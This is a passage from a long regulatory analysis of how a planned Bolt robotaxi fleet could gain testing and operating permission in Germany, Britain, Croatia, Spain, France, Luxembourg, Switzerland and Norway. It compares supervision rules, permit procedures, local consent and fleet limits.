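| Supervision | Constant, by someone on the spot | Remote, without constant monitoring |
| Where it may drive | Can be nationwide | Only in an approved area |
| Duration | Normally up to four years, with two-year extensions | No general time limit |

Bolt could use this route before the Midsize robotaxi exists. Lucid already has EU approvals for the Air and the Gravity, so Bolt could fit one of those cars with sensors and Nvidia's software and apply to test it. A Spanish testing permit would not be enough for tests in Germany. The car-parts maker Continental has asked for mutual recognition of testing permits in the EU because companies have difficulty moving test cars between countries.

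Under a testing permit, the supervisor must be present, and someone must be able to override the system on the spot. Fischer (2025), in slides from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), identifies this condition as a problem for vehicles without a driver's station. KBA can exempt test vehicles from two sections of the Road Traffic Act, from the general vehicle licensing regulations and from most of the ordinance, but not from the section of the ordinance that contains this condition.

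KBA therefore has to judge whether a car is safe with nobody physically present before the developer can test it that way on German roads. The state authority can reduce the risk by initially banning the cars from carrying passengers in a newly approved area. A company with a record of driverless operation abroad also has an advantage.

### Munich and Hamburg

On 27 April 2026, almost four years after the ordinance took effect, KBA told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit. KBA had approved about 250 vehicles for testing Level 3 or Level 4 functions.

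Uber and Momenta are working on a robotaxi project in Munich that uses Momenta's driving software. Momenta's August permit covers tests throughout Germany but does not allow regular driverless service. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had no German operating permit in April either. Until the KBA grants it one, any Waymo car that drives itself in Munich needs a testing permit and an on-site supervisor.

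In Hamburg, the Volkswagen subsidiary Moia began offering rides in self-driving ID. Buzz vans on 15 July 2026 to selected residents who had registered in advance, as trend's *VW-Tochter startet Fahrten mit selbstfahrenden Kleinbussen* (2026) reports. The vans serve Winterhude, Barmbek and Wandsbek, according to Tageblatt's *Hamburg* (2026), and Moia wants to use up to ten of them. The company started with five vans, and the free pilot should run until 2027, according to Haberler's *Volkswagen'in Moia'sı Almanya'da Robotaksi Pilot Hizmetini Başlatıyor* (2026).

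Every van has a safety driver, which indicates that Moia is using a testing permit. Passengers can book and ride in the vans, but this does not show that KBA considers them safe without a person on board. The application dates for the Moia and Momenta permits are not publicly known, so KBA's processing times cannot be calculated.

After years of concentrating on its own shuttle projects, Hamburg now seems willing to consider outside operators. Nahverkehr Hamburg's *Treffen mit Robotaxi-Anbietern* reported that the transport authority would meet eight providers on 4 November to discuss who may run driverless taxis and on what conditions. Bolt would benefit from contacting the authority before choosing an operating area.

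### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the government issued a separate ordinance on remote driving that lets a person outside the vehicle steer it, which the technical supervision may not do. This could help companies deliver empty rental cars or move vehicles between depots. It would be of little use for Bolt's robotaxis if they had EU approval, because the EU's driving-system rules do not let remote staff drive the car during service.

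A government bill from January 2026 proposed replacing "highly or fully automated" driving, the German term for Level 3, with "automated" driving, to distinguish it more clearly from "autonomous" driving at Level 4. The new wording would not make Level 4 permits quicker to obtain.

### Is the German system too strict?

The industry association Bitkom calls the German ordinance a milestone but argues in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that the move from testing to regular service has stalled. It wants authorities to stop checking the same things twice and to allow driverless testing in two steps. Two-step testing would close the gap described above, because companies could collect evidence without a safety driver before applying for a full permit. Tests could reasonably start with empty cars, low speeds and a small area.

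In a 2024 study by the research institute Fraunhofer IAO, companies also complained that the staff qualifications required for vehicle checks and technical supervision were too high. They have a good case on the daily checks. A trained mechanic can inspect tyres and clean sensors under an engineer's supervision, so it is hard to see why each person should need a master's certificate or an engineering qualification. Supervisors can already use assistants, which answers much of the complaint about their qualifications.

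Software updates are another difficulty. VDV, the association of German public transport companies, wants to avoid a new assessment of the whole system when an update only improves comfort. That makes sense if the developer can show that the update does not affect driving. But in a system based on trained models, a small change can have unintended effects, so KBA should not rely on the developer's claim that an update only improves comfort.

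Others defend the framework. VDV considers regular driverless service possible under existing law, with only details left to adjust. TÜV, an association of testing organisations, still regards Germany as a leader in approving such vehicles safely and considers the experience from testing permits essential. TÜV's members earn money from vehicle inspections, so it has an interest in keeping them. But Fraunhofer's study similarly concluded that the basic legal conditions exist and that the remaining problems lie mainly in how authorities apply them.

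The lack of operating permits does not prove that the law is the main obstacle. Mercedes-Benz and BMW obtained approval for Level 3 systems in Germany, then announced in early 2026 that they would drop them because of high costs and weak demand. Those systems were expensive options for private buyers, so the comparison with a taxi fleet is imperfect, but it shows that a company can win approval and still find its product unprofitable. KBA's first decision on a full Level 4 application would show much more clearly whether the developers' technology or the German procedure is delaying driverless service.

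## United Kingdom: authorisation, operator licence and passenger permit

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) is meant to be a single law covering driverless cars in Britain, from the assessment of the driving system to the sale of rides. Parliament passed it in May 2024, but by December 2026 the government had brought into force only the part on passenger services and a few smaller provisions. Companies that want to run driverless cars before the rest takes effect can apply to a pilot scheme, which uses older laws instead.

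### The sequence under the full Act

A car first needs ordinary approval from the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), either as a type or individually. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), a guide for applicants, warns that cars without a driver's seat or manual controls are unlikely to pass because the approval rules do not yet allow for such designs. A dual-mode Lucid would therefore be more likely to gain approval in Britain too.

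The car then needs authorisation as a self-driving vehicle from the Secretary of State for Transport. An authorisation can cover individual cars or every car of a type. The minister must be satisfied that the car can drive itself safely and legally in at least some places and conditions.

Officials will judge safety against a Statement of Safety Principles. Under the Act, these principles must be designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to improve road safety overall. British courts already use much the same standard to decide whether a person has driven carelessly. Like the competent-driver standard in the UN rules, the British standard could be stricter than the EU's comparison with human-driven vehicles. Suppose drivers in general injured ten people over a given distance and careful ones injured six. A system that injured eight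 would be safer than the average driver but would not meet the British standard. Accident statistics rarely separate careful drivers from the rest, so assessors will have to rely partly on judgement.

Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that answers for how the car drives. The government expects this to be the manufacturer or the developer of the driving system, according to its guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026). The entity must ensure that the car still meets the standard after entering service. The British rules could suit the partners better than the EU rules. Lucid could hold the vehicle approval while Nvidia or Bolt took responsibility for the driving, whereas under the EU rules Lucid would answer for Nvidia's software if it applied as manufacturer.

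If nobody in the car is responsible for it, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The operator detects and deals with problems such as breakdowns, and looks after maintenance. Bolt would be the obvious applicant for the operator licence. It would also need an automated passenger services permit, which covers the treatment of passengers, including safeguarding and accessibility.

| Permission | In force in December 2026? | Pilot scheme |
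|---|---|---|
| Vehicle approval | Yes | Same requirement |
| Authorisation as self-driving | No | A special order, and listing under a 2018 law |
| Authorised self-driving entity | No | Duties attached to the special order and permit |
| Operator licence | No | Assessment of the operator for the special order |
| Passenger permit | Yes, since 15 May 2026 | Same requirement |

### What the government still has to do

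The first provisions took effect on 1 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* explains that they extended the offence of tampering with a vehicle to self-driving equipment and its software. The part on passenger permits took effect in May, except for its section on civil sanctions. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the permit scheme, can therefore suspend or withdraw a permit if the holder breaks a condition, but it cannot yet impose the Act's financial penalties.

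The government intends to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. It still has to make regulations on authorisation, operator licensing and what happens when a car prompts a person to take over. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, its call for evidence, also covers changes to type-approval. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) adds data collection, cybersecurity, enforcement and incident investigations. The firm found no formal government response by the end of July, almost five months after the call closed. The consultation on the draft safety principles ran until 9 September.

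With so much unfinished, the 2027 date could easily slip. The government promised robotaxi services in London by spring 2026 and has already missed that target, according to *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026).

From 7 January 2027, regulations will bar companies from using words such as "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous" in marketing to British end users unless the government has listed or authorised the vehicle as able to drive itself. Bolt should avoid those words if it starts with human drivers at the wheel.

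### How the pilot scheme works

The pilot scheme opened to applications on 22 May 2026 and covers only vehicles that need no safety driver, even to monitor the car. The applicant requests a vehicle special order, an exemption under the Road Traffic Act 1988 for vehicles that cannot meet certain legal rules. For example, a driverless car would break the rule against leaving a vehicle unattended. The applicant must name each rule the car cannot meet, explain why, and show what keeps the car safe instead.

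VCA audits the developer's safety management system, reviews the safety case, and runs spot tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation. The pilot scheme already applies the Act's standard that the driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. VCA bases its assessment on the draft of what became UN Regulation 185, so Lucid could reuse evidence prepared for that regulation.

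The company running the cars must show that it can detect faults, help passengers, maintain the fleet and protect it from cyberattacks. Its remote staff may only advise the driving system. Officials check the written procedures and then visit the site to see whether employees follow them.

If the application succeeds, the minister issues the special order and lists the car as self-driving under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The decision is discretionary, so meeting the published requirements does not guarantee success.

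The guidance sets no yearly limit comparable to the EU's 1,500 vehicles. But a special order identifies each car by its registration or vehicle identification number, and the government designed the scheme for small-scale services, so it would be a poor basis for thousands of robotaxis. A large British fleet would probably have to wait until the minister can authorise a whole vehicle type under the full Act.

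### Applying for a passenger permit

The company that provides the rides applies for the permit and need not have built the car or its software. DVSA's *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit*, the online form, asks for:

- an operational plan, which should describe the area, vehicles, depots, control centres, insurance and complaints procedure
- a safety plan that explains how passengers will get help and what happens if the service fails
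- a plan for managing incidents
- evidence that the company can afford to run the service
- details of contractors and data handling
- a record of discussions with local authorities, emergency services and other interested groups
- safeguarding and accessibility measures

DVSA also considers the applicant's reputation, including any criminal convictions and licences it has lost. DVSA visits the operation and inspects the vehicles, and can do this while VCA is still assessing the driving system. There is no fee yet, but the government intends to introduce one.

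*The Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026) allow permits of up to five years, but the maximum during the pilot period is likely to be between 12 and 18 months. A holder can apply for renewal between six and two months before the permit expires, so with a 12-month permit, Bolt would have to apply between the sixth and tenth months. DVSA would have less than a year of service to judge, so Bolt would need good results quickly.

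While a service stays within its permit, the law does not treat its cars as taxis, private-hire vehicles or buses. In London, this means that the Metropolitan Public Carriage Act 1869, which covers taxis, and the Private Hire Vehicles (London) Act 1998 do not apply to them. In most of England outside London, the same is true of the Town Police Clauses Act 1847 and Part 2 of the Local Government (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1976. Plymouth's separate private-hire law does not apply either.

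Under a permit, Bolt would not need a private-hire licence for each robotaxi. But the exemption applies only to the vehicles and in the areas that the permit covers. If a robotaxi carried a paying passenger outside those areas, private-hire law would apply again, and Bolt could be running an unlicensed service.

A permit is optional for now, because companies can still use the older licences if they can meet the requirements. Once the full Act applies, the government expects to require a permit for every passenger service with nobody on board who is responsible for the vehicle.

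### Accessibility

The accessibility duties in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* mostly concern learning and reporting. Before granting a permit, DVSA must consider how much the service would improve understanding of how to serve older and disabled passengers. Every permit must require its holder to publish reports on the steps it takes to meet these passengers' needs and to protect passengers generally. The permit rules do not require a wheelchair-accessible car.

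Applicants must still explain how disabled people will book, communicate with staff, and get in and out of the car, including in an emergency. They must also provide for assistance dogs. A government advisory panel is helping to develop further guidance.

The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) objects that the vehicles on trial in London are not wheelchair accessible. Without a driver, some older and disabled passengers would also lose the person who helps them into the car. An ordinary Lucid SUV might satisfy DVSA if Bolt had a credible plan for these passengers, but a local authority could still refuse consent because of poor accessibility.

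### Local consent and Transport for London

DVSA cannot grant a permit for a taxi-like service without the consent of every taxi and private-hire licensing authority in whose area the service may operate. In London, that authority is Transport for London (TfL), the mayor's transport body.

TfL has six weeks to respond to a written request from DVSA. If DVSA asked on 1 March, the period would end on 11 April. If TfL does not answer in time, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats this as consent.

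TfL can only say yes or no, so it must seek any changes in earlier discussions with the applicant, which have no time limit. The Act lists no grounds for refusal. Government guidance suggests considering local transport policy, fleet size, pick-up points, parking and how far cars drive empty. TfL does not have to assess whether the car drives safely, because VCA and DVSA do that.

If TfL refuses consent, the application fails. The permit regulations provide for an internal review of DVSA's decisions, but the law gives applicants no specific right of appeal against TfL's. Bolt could challenge a refusal through TfL's own procedures or seek judicial review, in which a court would consider only whether TfL had acted lawfully. Even if TfL consents, DVSA must also consult the traffic authorities and emergency services that the service would substantially affect, and it can still refuse the permit.

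DVSA would also have to ask for TfL's consent again if Bolt wanted more cars than its permit allowed. But DVSA alone decides whether to suspend or withdraw a permit, for instance because cars repeatedly disrupt traffic, and it need only consider TfL's views. TfL therefore has good reason to start with small fleets and to refuse consent to a permit that sets no maximum number of cars.

### What TfL has said

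TfL has promised guidance on how it will decide, but by October it had given no publication date. Stonham (2026), in *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London*, reported TfL's warning in April that no existing autonomous vehicle met its licensing standards for paying passengers. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, has said that consent would depend on whether an application supports the objectives of his transport strategy. OnLondon's *‘Robocars’ will have to obey London rules, says TfL chief Andy Lord* notes that the strategy focuses on walking, cycling and public transport. Bolt could struggle to meet that test, since a fleet of cars could easily draw passengers away from buses.

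Anonymous sources told the *Financial Times* that London's robotaxis were late because TfL had not produced the guidelines. Kersley also blames limits in the technology and disputes within TfL and City Hall. Missing guidance cannot delay an application once DVSA has formally requested TfL's consent, because TfL's silence then counts as approval. But companies may still wait to apply, because they do not know what TfL will accept and would have to start again if refused.

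It is unclear how far any application has got. The trade association techUK said in July that pilot applications were awaiting TfL's approval. However, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported in September that no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London. They could both be right if techUK was referring to informal discussions.

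The London Assembly committee wants the government to transfer the permit power to TfL, including the power to withdraw permits and limit fleet sizes (EconoTimes, *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap*, 2026). Wright considers the committee's case persuasive (*London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*, 2026). The transport department has no plans to change the roles. Connick, one of its officials, argues that national permits keep safety standards consistent and make better use of expertise (*Automated passenger services permitting in London*, 2026).

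The department has the stronger argument on safety, because few local authorities could assess a driving system. The committee is more convincing on fleet size and withdrawal, because congestion is a local problem and TfL can do little about a service that turns out badly.

### What companies may do in London

Companies can test self-driving cars on British roads without a special permit, but they must insure the car, keep it roadworthy, and have a competent, licensed safety driver ready to take control. They should also follow a government code of practice, although it is not legally binding. Transport for London (TfL) encourages companies to tell it about trials but acknowledges that they do not always need its permission.

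Carrying paying passengers requires a licence or permit. Uber and the British software company Wayve used private-hire licences when they began selling rides on 3 September 2026. TfL had approved up to 15 supervised cars for a one-year trial, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). The service started with 12 cars, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers in London.

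Each Wayve car has a licensed driver in the driver's seat who remains legally responsible even while the software is driving. This can be hard to tell from the headlines. The Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) includes a photograph of a driver with hands ready to intervene. On 1 November, EconoTimes reported that the rides still carried drivers.

Waymo has tested cars in London but is not publicly known to have permission to carry paying passengers there. Its policy head for the UK and Europe told Highways Magazine that it provides over 500,000 driverless rides a week in eleven American metropolitan areas. DVSA can take such experience into account, but the London Assembly committee doubts that safety results from American cities will carry over to London's more complex streets. The committee also heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport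 agency when robotaxis arrived there and questioned the operators' safety claims.

Baidu, a Chinese technology company, partners with Uber and Lyft. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* names Baidu alongside Waymo and Wayve in its account of British trials.

| Companies | Testing with a safety driver | Paid rides with a driver | Driverless passenger service |
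|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Lawful without a special permit | No known permission | No known permission |
| Wayve and Uber | Lawful without a special permit | Up to 15 cars for one year | No known permission |
| Baidu with Uber or Lyft | Lawful without a special permit | No known permission | No known permission |

### What Bolt could file now

Bolt could begin work in Britain before Lucid has finished its car, but most of the formal applications would have to wait.

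| Step | Possible without the finished Lucid? |
|---|---|
| Early talks with VCA, DVSA and TfL | Yes, with an outline of the car and service |
| Tests with a safety driver | Yes, in another car and without a special permit |
| Paid rides with a licensed driver | Yes, if TfL licenses another suitable car for private hire |
| Approval of the Lucid robotaxi | No |
| Special order and listing | Only for another car with a finished driving system |
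| Passenger permit | Only for a service using such a car |
| Authorisation and operator licence | No, because these parts of the Act are not in force |

Bolt could test a converted Lucid Gravity, as it could in Germany. The Gravity's EU approval would not be enough to register it in Britain, so Bolt would need individual approval or a prototype registration, which restricts how Bolt can use the car. Left-hand drive need not be a problem, since Waymo was running a left-hand-drive Jaguar in the City of London in March.

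To charge for supervised rides, Bolt would have to use private-hire licences, like Uber and Wayve. The Act allows passenger permits for trials with a safety driver, but DVSA's current form is only for services without one. Bolt therefore could not use a permit to avoid private-hire rules while its software still needed supervision.

Bolt could also draft much of a permit application, including the sections on its finances, staff training, complaints procedure and safeguarding policy. But DVSA accepts only full applications, which must include a description of the vehicles and evidence of insurance. Bolt could file sooner if another supplier had a car ready for driverless service. That would help Bolt gain experience and build a relationship with TfL, but VCA would still have to assess the Lucid separately.

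*Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis* reports that Andy Lord, TfL's head, has confirmed that companies could seek to use driverless vehicles for shopping and food deliveries without TfL's approval. But a delivery car would still need a special order and listing, so offering deliveries would not help Bolt use an unfinished Lucid.

Lucid expects to launch its first Midsize model in the second half of 2027, when the government also hopes to complete the new system. If both meet that schedule, the partners may do better to prepare for full authorisation than to seek a short pilot permit for the same car. They should still collect the evidence the pilot scheme requires, because it would be useful under either system and the government may miss its date.

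### Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

The pilot scheme's vehicle requirements apply throughout Great Britain, so Lucid would not need separate special orders just because England, Scotland and Wales have different governments. DVSA handles passenger permits for taxi-like services in England, while the Scottish and Welsh ministers are the permit authorities in their own countries. The UK government remains responsible for permits for bus-like services throughout Great Britain.

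The 2026 permit regulations do not cover taxi-like services in Scotland or Wales, and operators cannot use DVSA's form to apply for permits for them. Bolt would have to ask the Scottish or Welsh government which procedure to use before planning a service in Edinburgh or Cardiff. A Scottish permit would set aside the hire-car rules in the Civic Government (Scotland) Act 1982, but each licensing authority concerned would still have to consent.

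The permit regulations do not extend to Northern Ireland. An EU-approved Lucid could meet the vehicle-approval rules there, but Bolt could not use a British passenger permit to run it as a robotaxi in Belfast.

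## France, Spain, Croatia and other national routes

Bolt would face a different approval system in almost every EU country it entered. Croatia licenses robotaxi companies nationally but lets cities decide where the cars may drive. France has a permanent procedure similar to the one for approving a tram line. Spain, Bolt's first market, runs a national testing programme. Bolt is taking part in its first pilot in Luxembourg.

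### Croatia: who can ride without a driver

Verne, a Croatian company in the Rimac Group, opened a paid robotaxi service in Zagreb on 8 April 2026. It started with ten cars for selected customers, according to The Star's *Europe's first commercial robotaxi service rolls out in Croatia* (2026). Verne and Pony.ai divide the work much as Bolt's plan does. EVMagz reports that Verne owns the fleet and deals with regulators, while Pony.ai supplies the driving technology. The cars ran from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. in an area of about 90 square kilometres that included the airport.

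In May, about 300 people could use Verne's app and another 4,000 were on the waiting list. Every car had a safety operator on board, which Claims Journal (2026) attributed to local regulations. Uber customers could book the cars from August, again with a licensed operator (AutoTechInsight, *Uber, Verne and Ponyai. launch autonomous rides in Zagreb*).

Rides with nobody in the driver's seat began in September. In *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*, Popa (2026) calls them the first driverless passenger rides in Europe and says that passengers book through Uber. But these are test rides open only to invited passengers, according to EVwire and Avto-magazin's *Zagreb naredil velik korak proti robotaksijem* (2026). They follow a 22-kilometre route between Verne's head office and the airport (Poslovni dnevnik, *Verne i Pony.ai počeli s potpuno autonomnim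 testnim vožnjama robotaksijem u Zagrebu*, 2026).

In October the driverless service was still in its test phase. It was expected to open to the public in 2027, according to tportal's *Verne* (2026). Verne's staff will use it first. Oslobođenje's *Verne u Zagrebu pokreće uslugu potpuno autonomne vožnje, bez vozača u vozilu* (2026) reports that the company plans a fleet of 30 cars and more than 100 kilometres of routes. An ordinary customer who books a robotaxi in Zagreb should therefore still expect an operator in the car.

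The driverless rides also cover much less of the city than the supervised ones. A fixed route between an office and an airport is closer to the hub-to-hub use in the EU's rules for automated driving systems than to a taxi service, where passengers choose their destination. Bolt's target of 25,000 cars is more than 800 times the size of the fleet Verne plans for Zagreb.

### The Croatian licence

Two bills that the Croatian government sent to parliament in autumn 2024 set out the legal framework. *Konačni prijedlog zakona o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o prijevozu* (Vlada Republike Hrvatske, 2024) creates a licence for companies that carry passengers in fully automated vehicles. *Konačni prijedlog zakona o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o sigurnosti prometa* (Vlada Republike Hrvatske, 2024) covers how the cars behave on the road and who is responsible for them.

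The road-safety changes appear to be in force. The evidence is a later inspection ordinance from the Ministarstvo unutarnjih poslova. *Pravilnik o dopunama Pravilnika o tehničkim pregledima vozila na cesti* cites an amendment published in 2024 and adds rules for fully automated vehicles. The details below come from the two bills, so the final wording may differ, particularly in the transport law.

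The transport ministry issues the licence. To get one, a company must:

- be established in Croatia, with a good reputation, sound finances and no tax debts
- own at least one registered, fully automated vehicle
- prove that its vehicles meet the approval rules
- have the local authority's approval
- employ or contract a qualified transport manager
- have enough operators for the number of cars on the road
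- pass a test in which the ministry tries out the service with a sample car in real traffic

The Croatian ministry is unusual in testing the service that passengers receive as well as whether the car drives safely. A German permit and a British special order depend mainly on safe driving. If the ministry refuses a licence, the company can challenge the decision in court but not through an administrative appeal.

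A licensed company may start rides only in the area named in its licence. Passengers must book through an app that shows the route and the maximum price in advance. In return, the cars may stop at bus stops and taxi ranks and use bus lanes, which could make them quicker than private cars in heavy traffic.

The bill ties the number of cars to the number of operators, at a ratio the minister sets in a separate ordinance. It sets no maximum fleet size. This is a better control than a fixed limit, because a company can expand when it has the staff to help its passengers.

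Croatian rules also accept a national certificate for an individual vehicle as proof of approval. That may explain how the Zagreb service could start even though no robotaxi is publicly known to have EU approval for its driving system. It is unclear whether the driverless rides rely on the full passenger licence or on the testing rules. HINA's *Croatia prepares legal framework for approval of driverless and automated vehicles* (2024) reports that an interior ministry official said in October 2024 that self-driving cars could be used only in a restricted test area.

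### Operators, fines and bans in Croatia

An operator may sit in the car or work remotely, and has much the same powers as remote staff have under the EU driving-system rules. Operators need a driving licence and a professional qualification, and must be in Croatia while working. Bolt therefore could not supervise cars in Zagreb from a control room in Tallinn.

This would become expensive if many countries had the same rule. Suppose Bolt had ten cars on the road in each of ten countries at three in the morning, and one operator could look after 50 cars. A shared control room would need two operators, while ten national control rooms would need at least ten. The difference would shrink as the fleets grew, but Bolt would have to pay for it in the early years, when it had few passengers. The Croatian government has a reasonable motive, since its police can question an operator in Zagreb more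 easily than one abroad. But requiring operators abroad to answer to Croatian authorities could achieve much the same.

The owner of the car is responsible for traffic offences, unless someone tampered with the car or another person was at fault. Bolt intends to own its fleet, so it could not pass a speeding fine on to Nvidia under traffic law, though it could agree with its suppliers on who pays.

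In Croatia, if a car drives itself outside its approved area without permission, the owner faces a fine of €10,000 to €132,000, and the authorities temporarily seize the car after a repeat offence. In Germany, the authority must revoke the area approval for the same mistake. The Croatian penalty seems more proportionate, because one car with a faulty map would not necessarily stop the whole service.

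If a type of vehicle substantially endangers safety when no operator has intervened, Croatia's interior ministry must ban that type until the company has corrected the defect. Bolt could suddenly lose the use of every Lucid robotaxi in the country, and again could only challenge the ban in court. The rule is severe but sensible, because cars of one type are likely to share the same software fault.

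The Croatian bill also allows fines of €1,000 to €5,000 for anyone who deliberately obstructs a driverless vehicle, for example by forcing it into an unnecessary emergency stop. A robotaxi that always yields is easy to obstruct, so other countries may need a similar rule.

### Spain: a permit to test

The Spanish traffic authority, the DGT, launched a national testing programme called ES-AV in July 2025. Developers move through three phases as their technology matures, and the last is for systems close to deployment. The programme means they don't have to apply separately in every province. But Catalonia and the Basque Country have their own traffic authorities, so tests in Barcelona or Bilbao may involve those authorities as well as the DGT.

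WeRide, a Chinese developer of driving systems, and Uber have announced a trial in Madrid, as Travel Tomorrow (2026) notes. In September 2026 they reportedly received Spain's first national permit for Level 4 vehicles. This would be an important step for the programme, but a testing permit does much less than the word "national" suggests:

| What Bolt needs in Madrid | Would WeRide and Uber's permit help? |
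|---|---|
| Permission to test Lucid cars with Nvidia software | No, Bolt needs its own authorisation |
| EU approval of the production car and its driving system | No, a test permit is not type-approval |
| Permission for a permanent driverless service | No, the programme is for testing |
| A licence to sell rides | No, passenger transport has separate rules |

The permit could still help Bolt indirectly. By the time Bolt applies, the DGT will have examined at least one robotaxi project and decided what evidence it wants. City officials will also have seen how the cars behave around buses, taxis and delivery vans.

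Spanish traffic law already requires whoever is responsible for an automated driving system to tell the DGT what the system can do and in which conditions it works, both when the car is registered and after each update. Providing this information does not give the car a right to operate without a driver.

Hervé de Tréglodé, a transport specialist, considers Madrid and London ready for driverless cars and thinks commercial services could start in 2027, according to China Daily's *Europe gives green light to driverless cars* (2026). That looks optimistic for London, because the British rules are unfinished and it is uncertain whether Transport for London will consent. In Madrid the date might be possible for a company already testing there. Bolt plans only to begin collecting data in 2027, so it is unlikely to be among the first.

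Press coverage can make Spain and its neighbours seem further ahead than they are. Euronews' *From Madrid to Zagreb, Europe's autonomous vehicles are multiplying* (2026) describes a "wave of approvals" that includes Tesla's FSD. FSD still needs a driver, so its approval doesn't show whether a Spanish authority would accept a car with an empty driver's seat.

### France: three safety files

France has had permanent rules for driverless passenger services since September 2022. Decree 2021-873 treats the service as an "automated road transport system", which includes the vehicles, any roadside equipment, the remote staff, and the rules for operation and maintenance. The system may run only on routes or in zones defined in advance. The rules cover individual transport as well as buses, so they can apply to robotaxis.

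The system must be at least as safe as comparable existing services. This is a familiar principle in French public transport, where engineers use it for trams and metros. The companies have to demonstrate it in three successive files:

| File | What it must show | Likely author in the Bolt plan |
|---|---|---|
| Design file for the technical system | The vehicles and equipment are safe on certain kinds of roads | Lucid, with evidence from Nvidia |
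| Preliminary safety file | The system suits the particular route or zone, and the remaining risks have planned solutions | Bolt |
| Safety file | The finished service, including staff and procedures, is safe enough to open | Bolt |

An outside assessor examines each file and gives an opinion. Assessors need approval from the STRMTG, a technical service of the transport ministry that also oversees the safety of cable cars and trams. If the opinion on the last file is favourable, the organiser decides whether to open the service. The organiser is normally the local transport authority for a public bus line, but it could be Bolt for a commercial robotaxi service.

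Suppose Bolt wanted to start in Lyon. The design file might show that the Lucid can handle city streets with a 50 km/h limit, marked bus lanes and ordinary traffic lights. For the preliminary file, Bolt would survey a district for anything the design file doesn't cover. If it found a junction where a tram crosses without lights, it could leave out the junction, ask the city to change it, or show that the car can deal with trams. Before opening, Bolt would test the cars in the district and document the results, along with the training of its remote staff.

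If Bolt later expanded to Marseille, it could use the same design file, provided the file covered the kind of streets found there. It would still need new files for the local zone, because each city's streets are examined separately. The main advantage of the French system is that engineers assess the technology only once.

The weakness is that the organiser may have a strong commercial interest in opening the service. Much then depends on the outside assessor, whom the companies pay. Approval by the STRMTG and the assessor's need to keep its reputation provide some protection, but in Germany or Britain, a company has to convince a public authority before it can start.

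The French procedure also does not replace vehicle approval, so Lucid would still need EU approval for the production car, and its safety case could supply much of the design file. Companies that only want to test can apply to the transport minister for an experimental permit. In 2025, WeRide received French permission to run a minibus without anyone on board in the Drôme department, more than a year before the driverless rides in Zagreb. Verne's claim to be first therefore holds for robotaxis but not for driverless passenger vehicles in general.

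### Luxembourg: Bolt's own pilot

Bolt's first pilot began in Luxembourg in June 2026, with Pony.ai and Stellantis. Alvarez (2026), in *Luxembourg*, reports that the pilot uses midsize Stellantis vans fitted with Pony.ai's seventh-generation driving system. The vans are not yet driverless, but the partners hope they will be by the end of the test programme.

Luxembourg's attitude to testing was part of its appeal to Pony.ai, which has its European division there and received a test permit from the transport ministry in 2025. Peng Jun, who runs Pony.ai, praises the country's "forward-looking regulatory environment", though he has an incentive to do so because his company is about to run tests there.

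The Luxembourg pilot shows how little one country's permission counts in another. Bolt and its partners started at the testing stage there, although the same generation of Pony.ai's system was already carrying paying passengers in Zagreb. Even after the Zagreb cars began driving without operators, Bolt could not use that permission to remove the operators from its Luxembourg vans. A separate test would have made sense even if the two countries had shared one permit, because the Stellantis van has a different size, shape and braking system from the Zagreb cars.

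The pilot will probably help Bolt prepare to run a service more than it will help get the Lucid approved. It includes fleet operations, connecting the vans to Bolt's app and coordinating with regulators. Bolt can learn how often passengers need help, how its staff respond when a van stops in a bad place, and what a ministry wants to know about an incident. These lessons could be useful in Madrid or Munich, and might help Lucid show an approval authority that Bolt has a working safety organisation.

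The driving record of a Stellantis van with Pony.ai's software is almost no evidence of how safely a Lucid with Nvidia's would drive. Even if the vans completed a year without a crash, Lucid would still have to prove that its own car could brake for a cyclist.

### Switzerland and Norway

Switzerland, which is outside the EU, has allowed driverless vehicles on approved routes since March 2025. The cantons approve the routes, and an operator in a control centre must monitor the vehicles. Swiss Post and Baidu's Apollo Go are preparing a pilot under these rules. Bolt could therefore face one set of national rules but separate decisions in Zurich and Geneva, much as it would in the German states.

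Norway has had a law on testing self-driving vehicles since 2018, and its road administration handles applications. The law allows tests without a driver if the applicant can show that they are safe. Norway belongs to the European Economic Area and applies EU vehicle-approval rules, so an EU-approved Lucid should be easier to register there than in Britain. Bolt would still need Norwegian permission to run it without a driver.

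The table compares the systems as they apply to a company like Bolt. None of the six countries automatically accepts another's permission to operate.

| Country | Testing or permanent service | Human on board | Who decides | Area | Fleet limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia | Paid service with operators, driverless rides in testing | Not needed in principle, but still present for the general public | Transport ministry, with local approval | Named in the licence | No fixed number, but enough operators |
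| Spain | National testing programme | Depends on the permit and test phase | DGT | Set for each test | Set for each test |
| France | Permanent service possible | Not needed if the safety files support it | Organiser, after an outside assessor's opinion | Predefined routes or zones | No general number |
| Luxembourg | Testing | Yes, in Bolt's pilot so far | Transport ministry | Set for each test | Set for each test |
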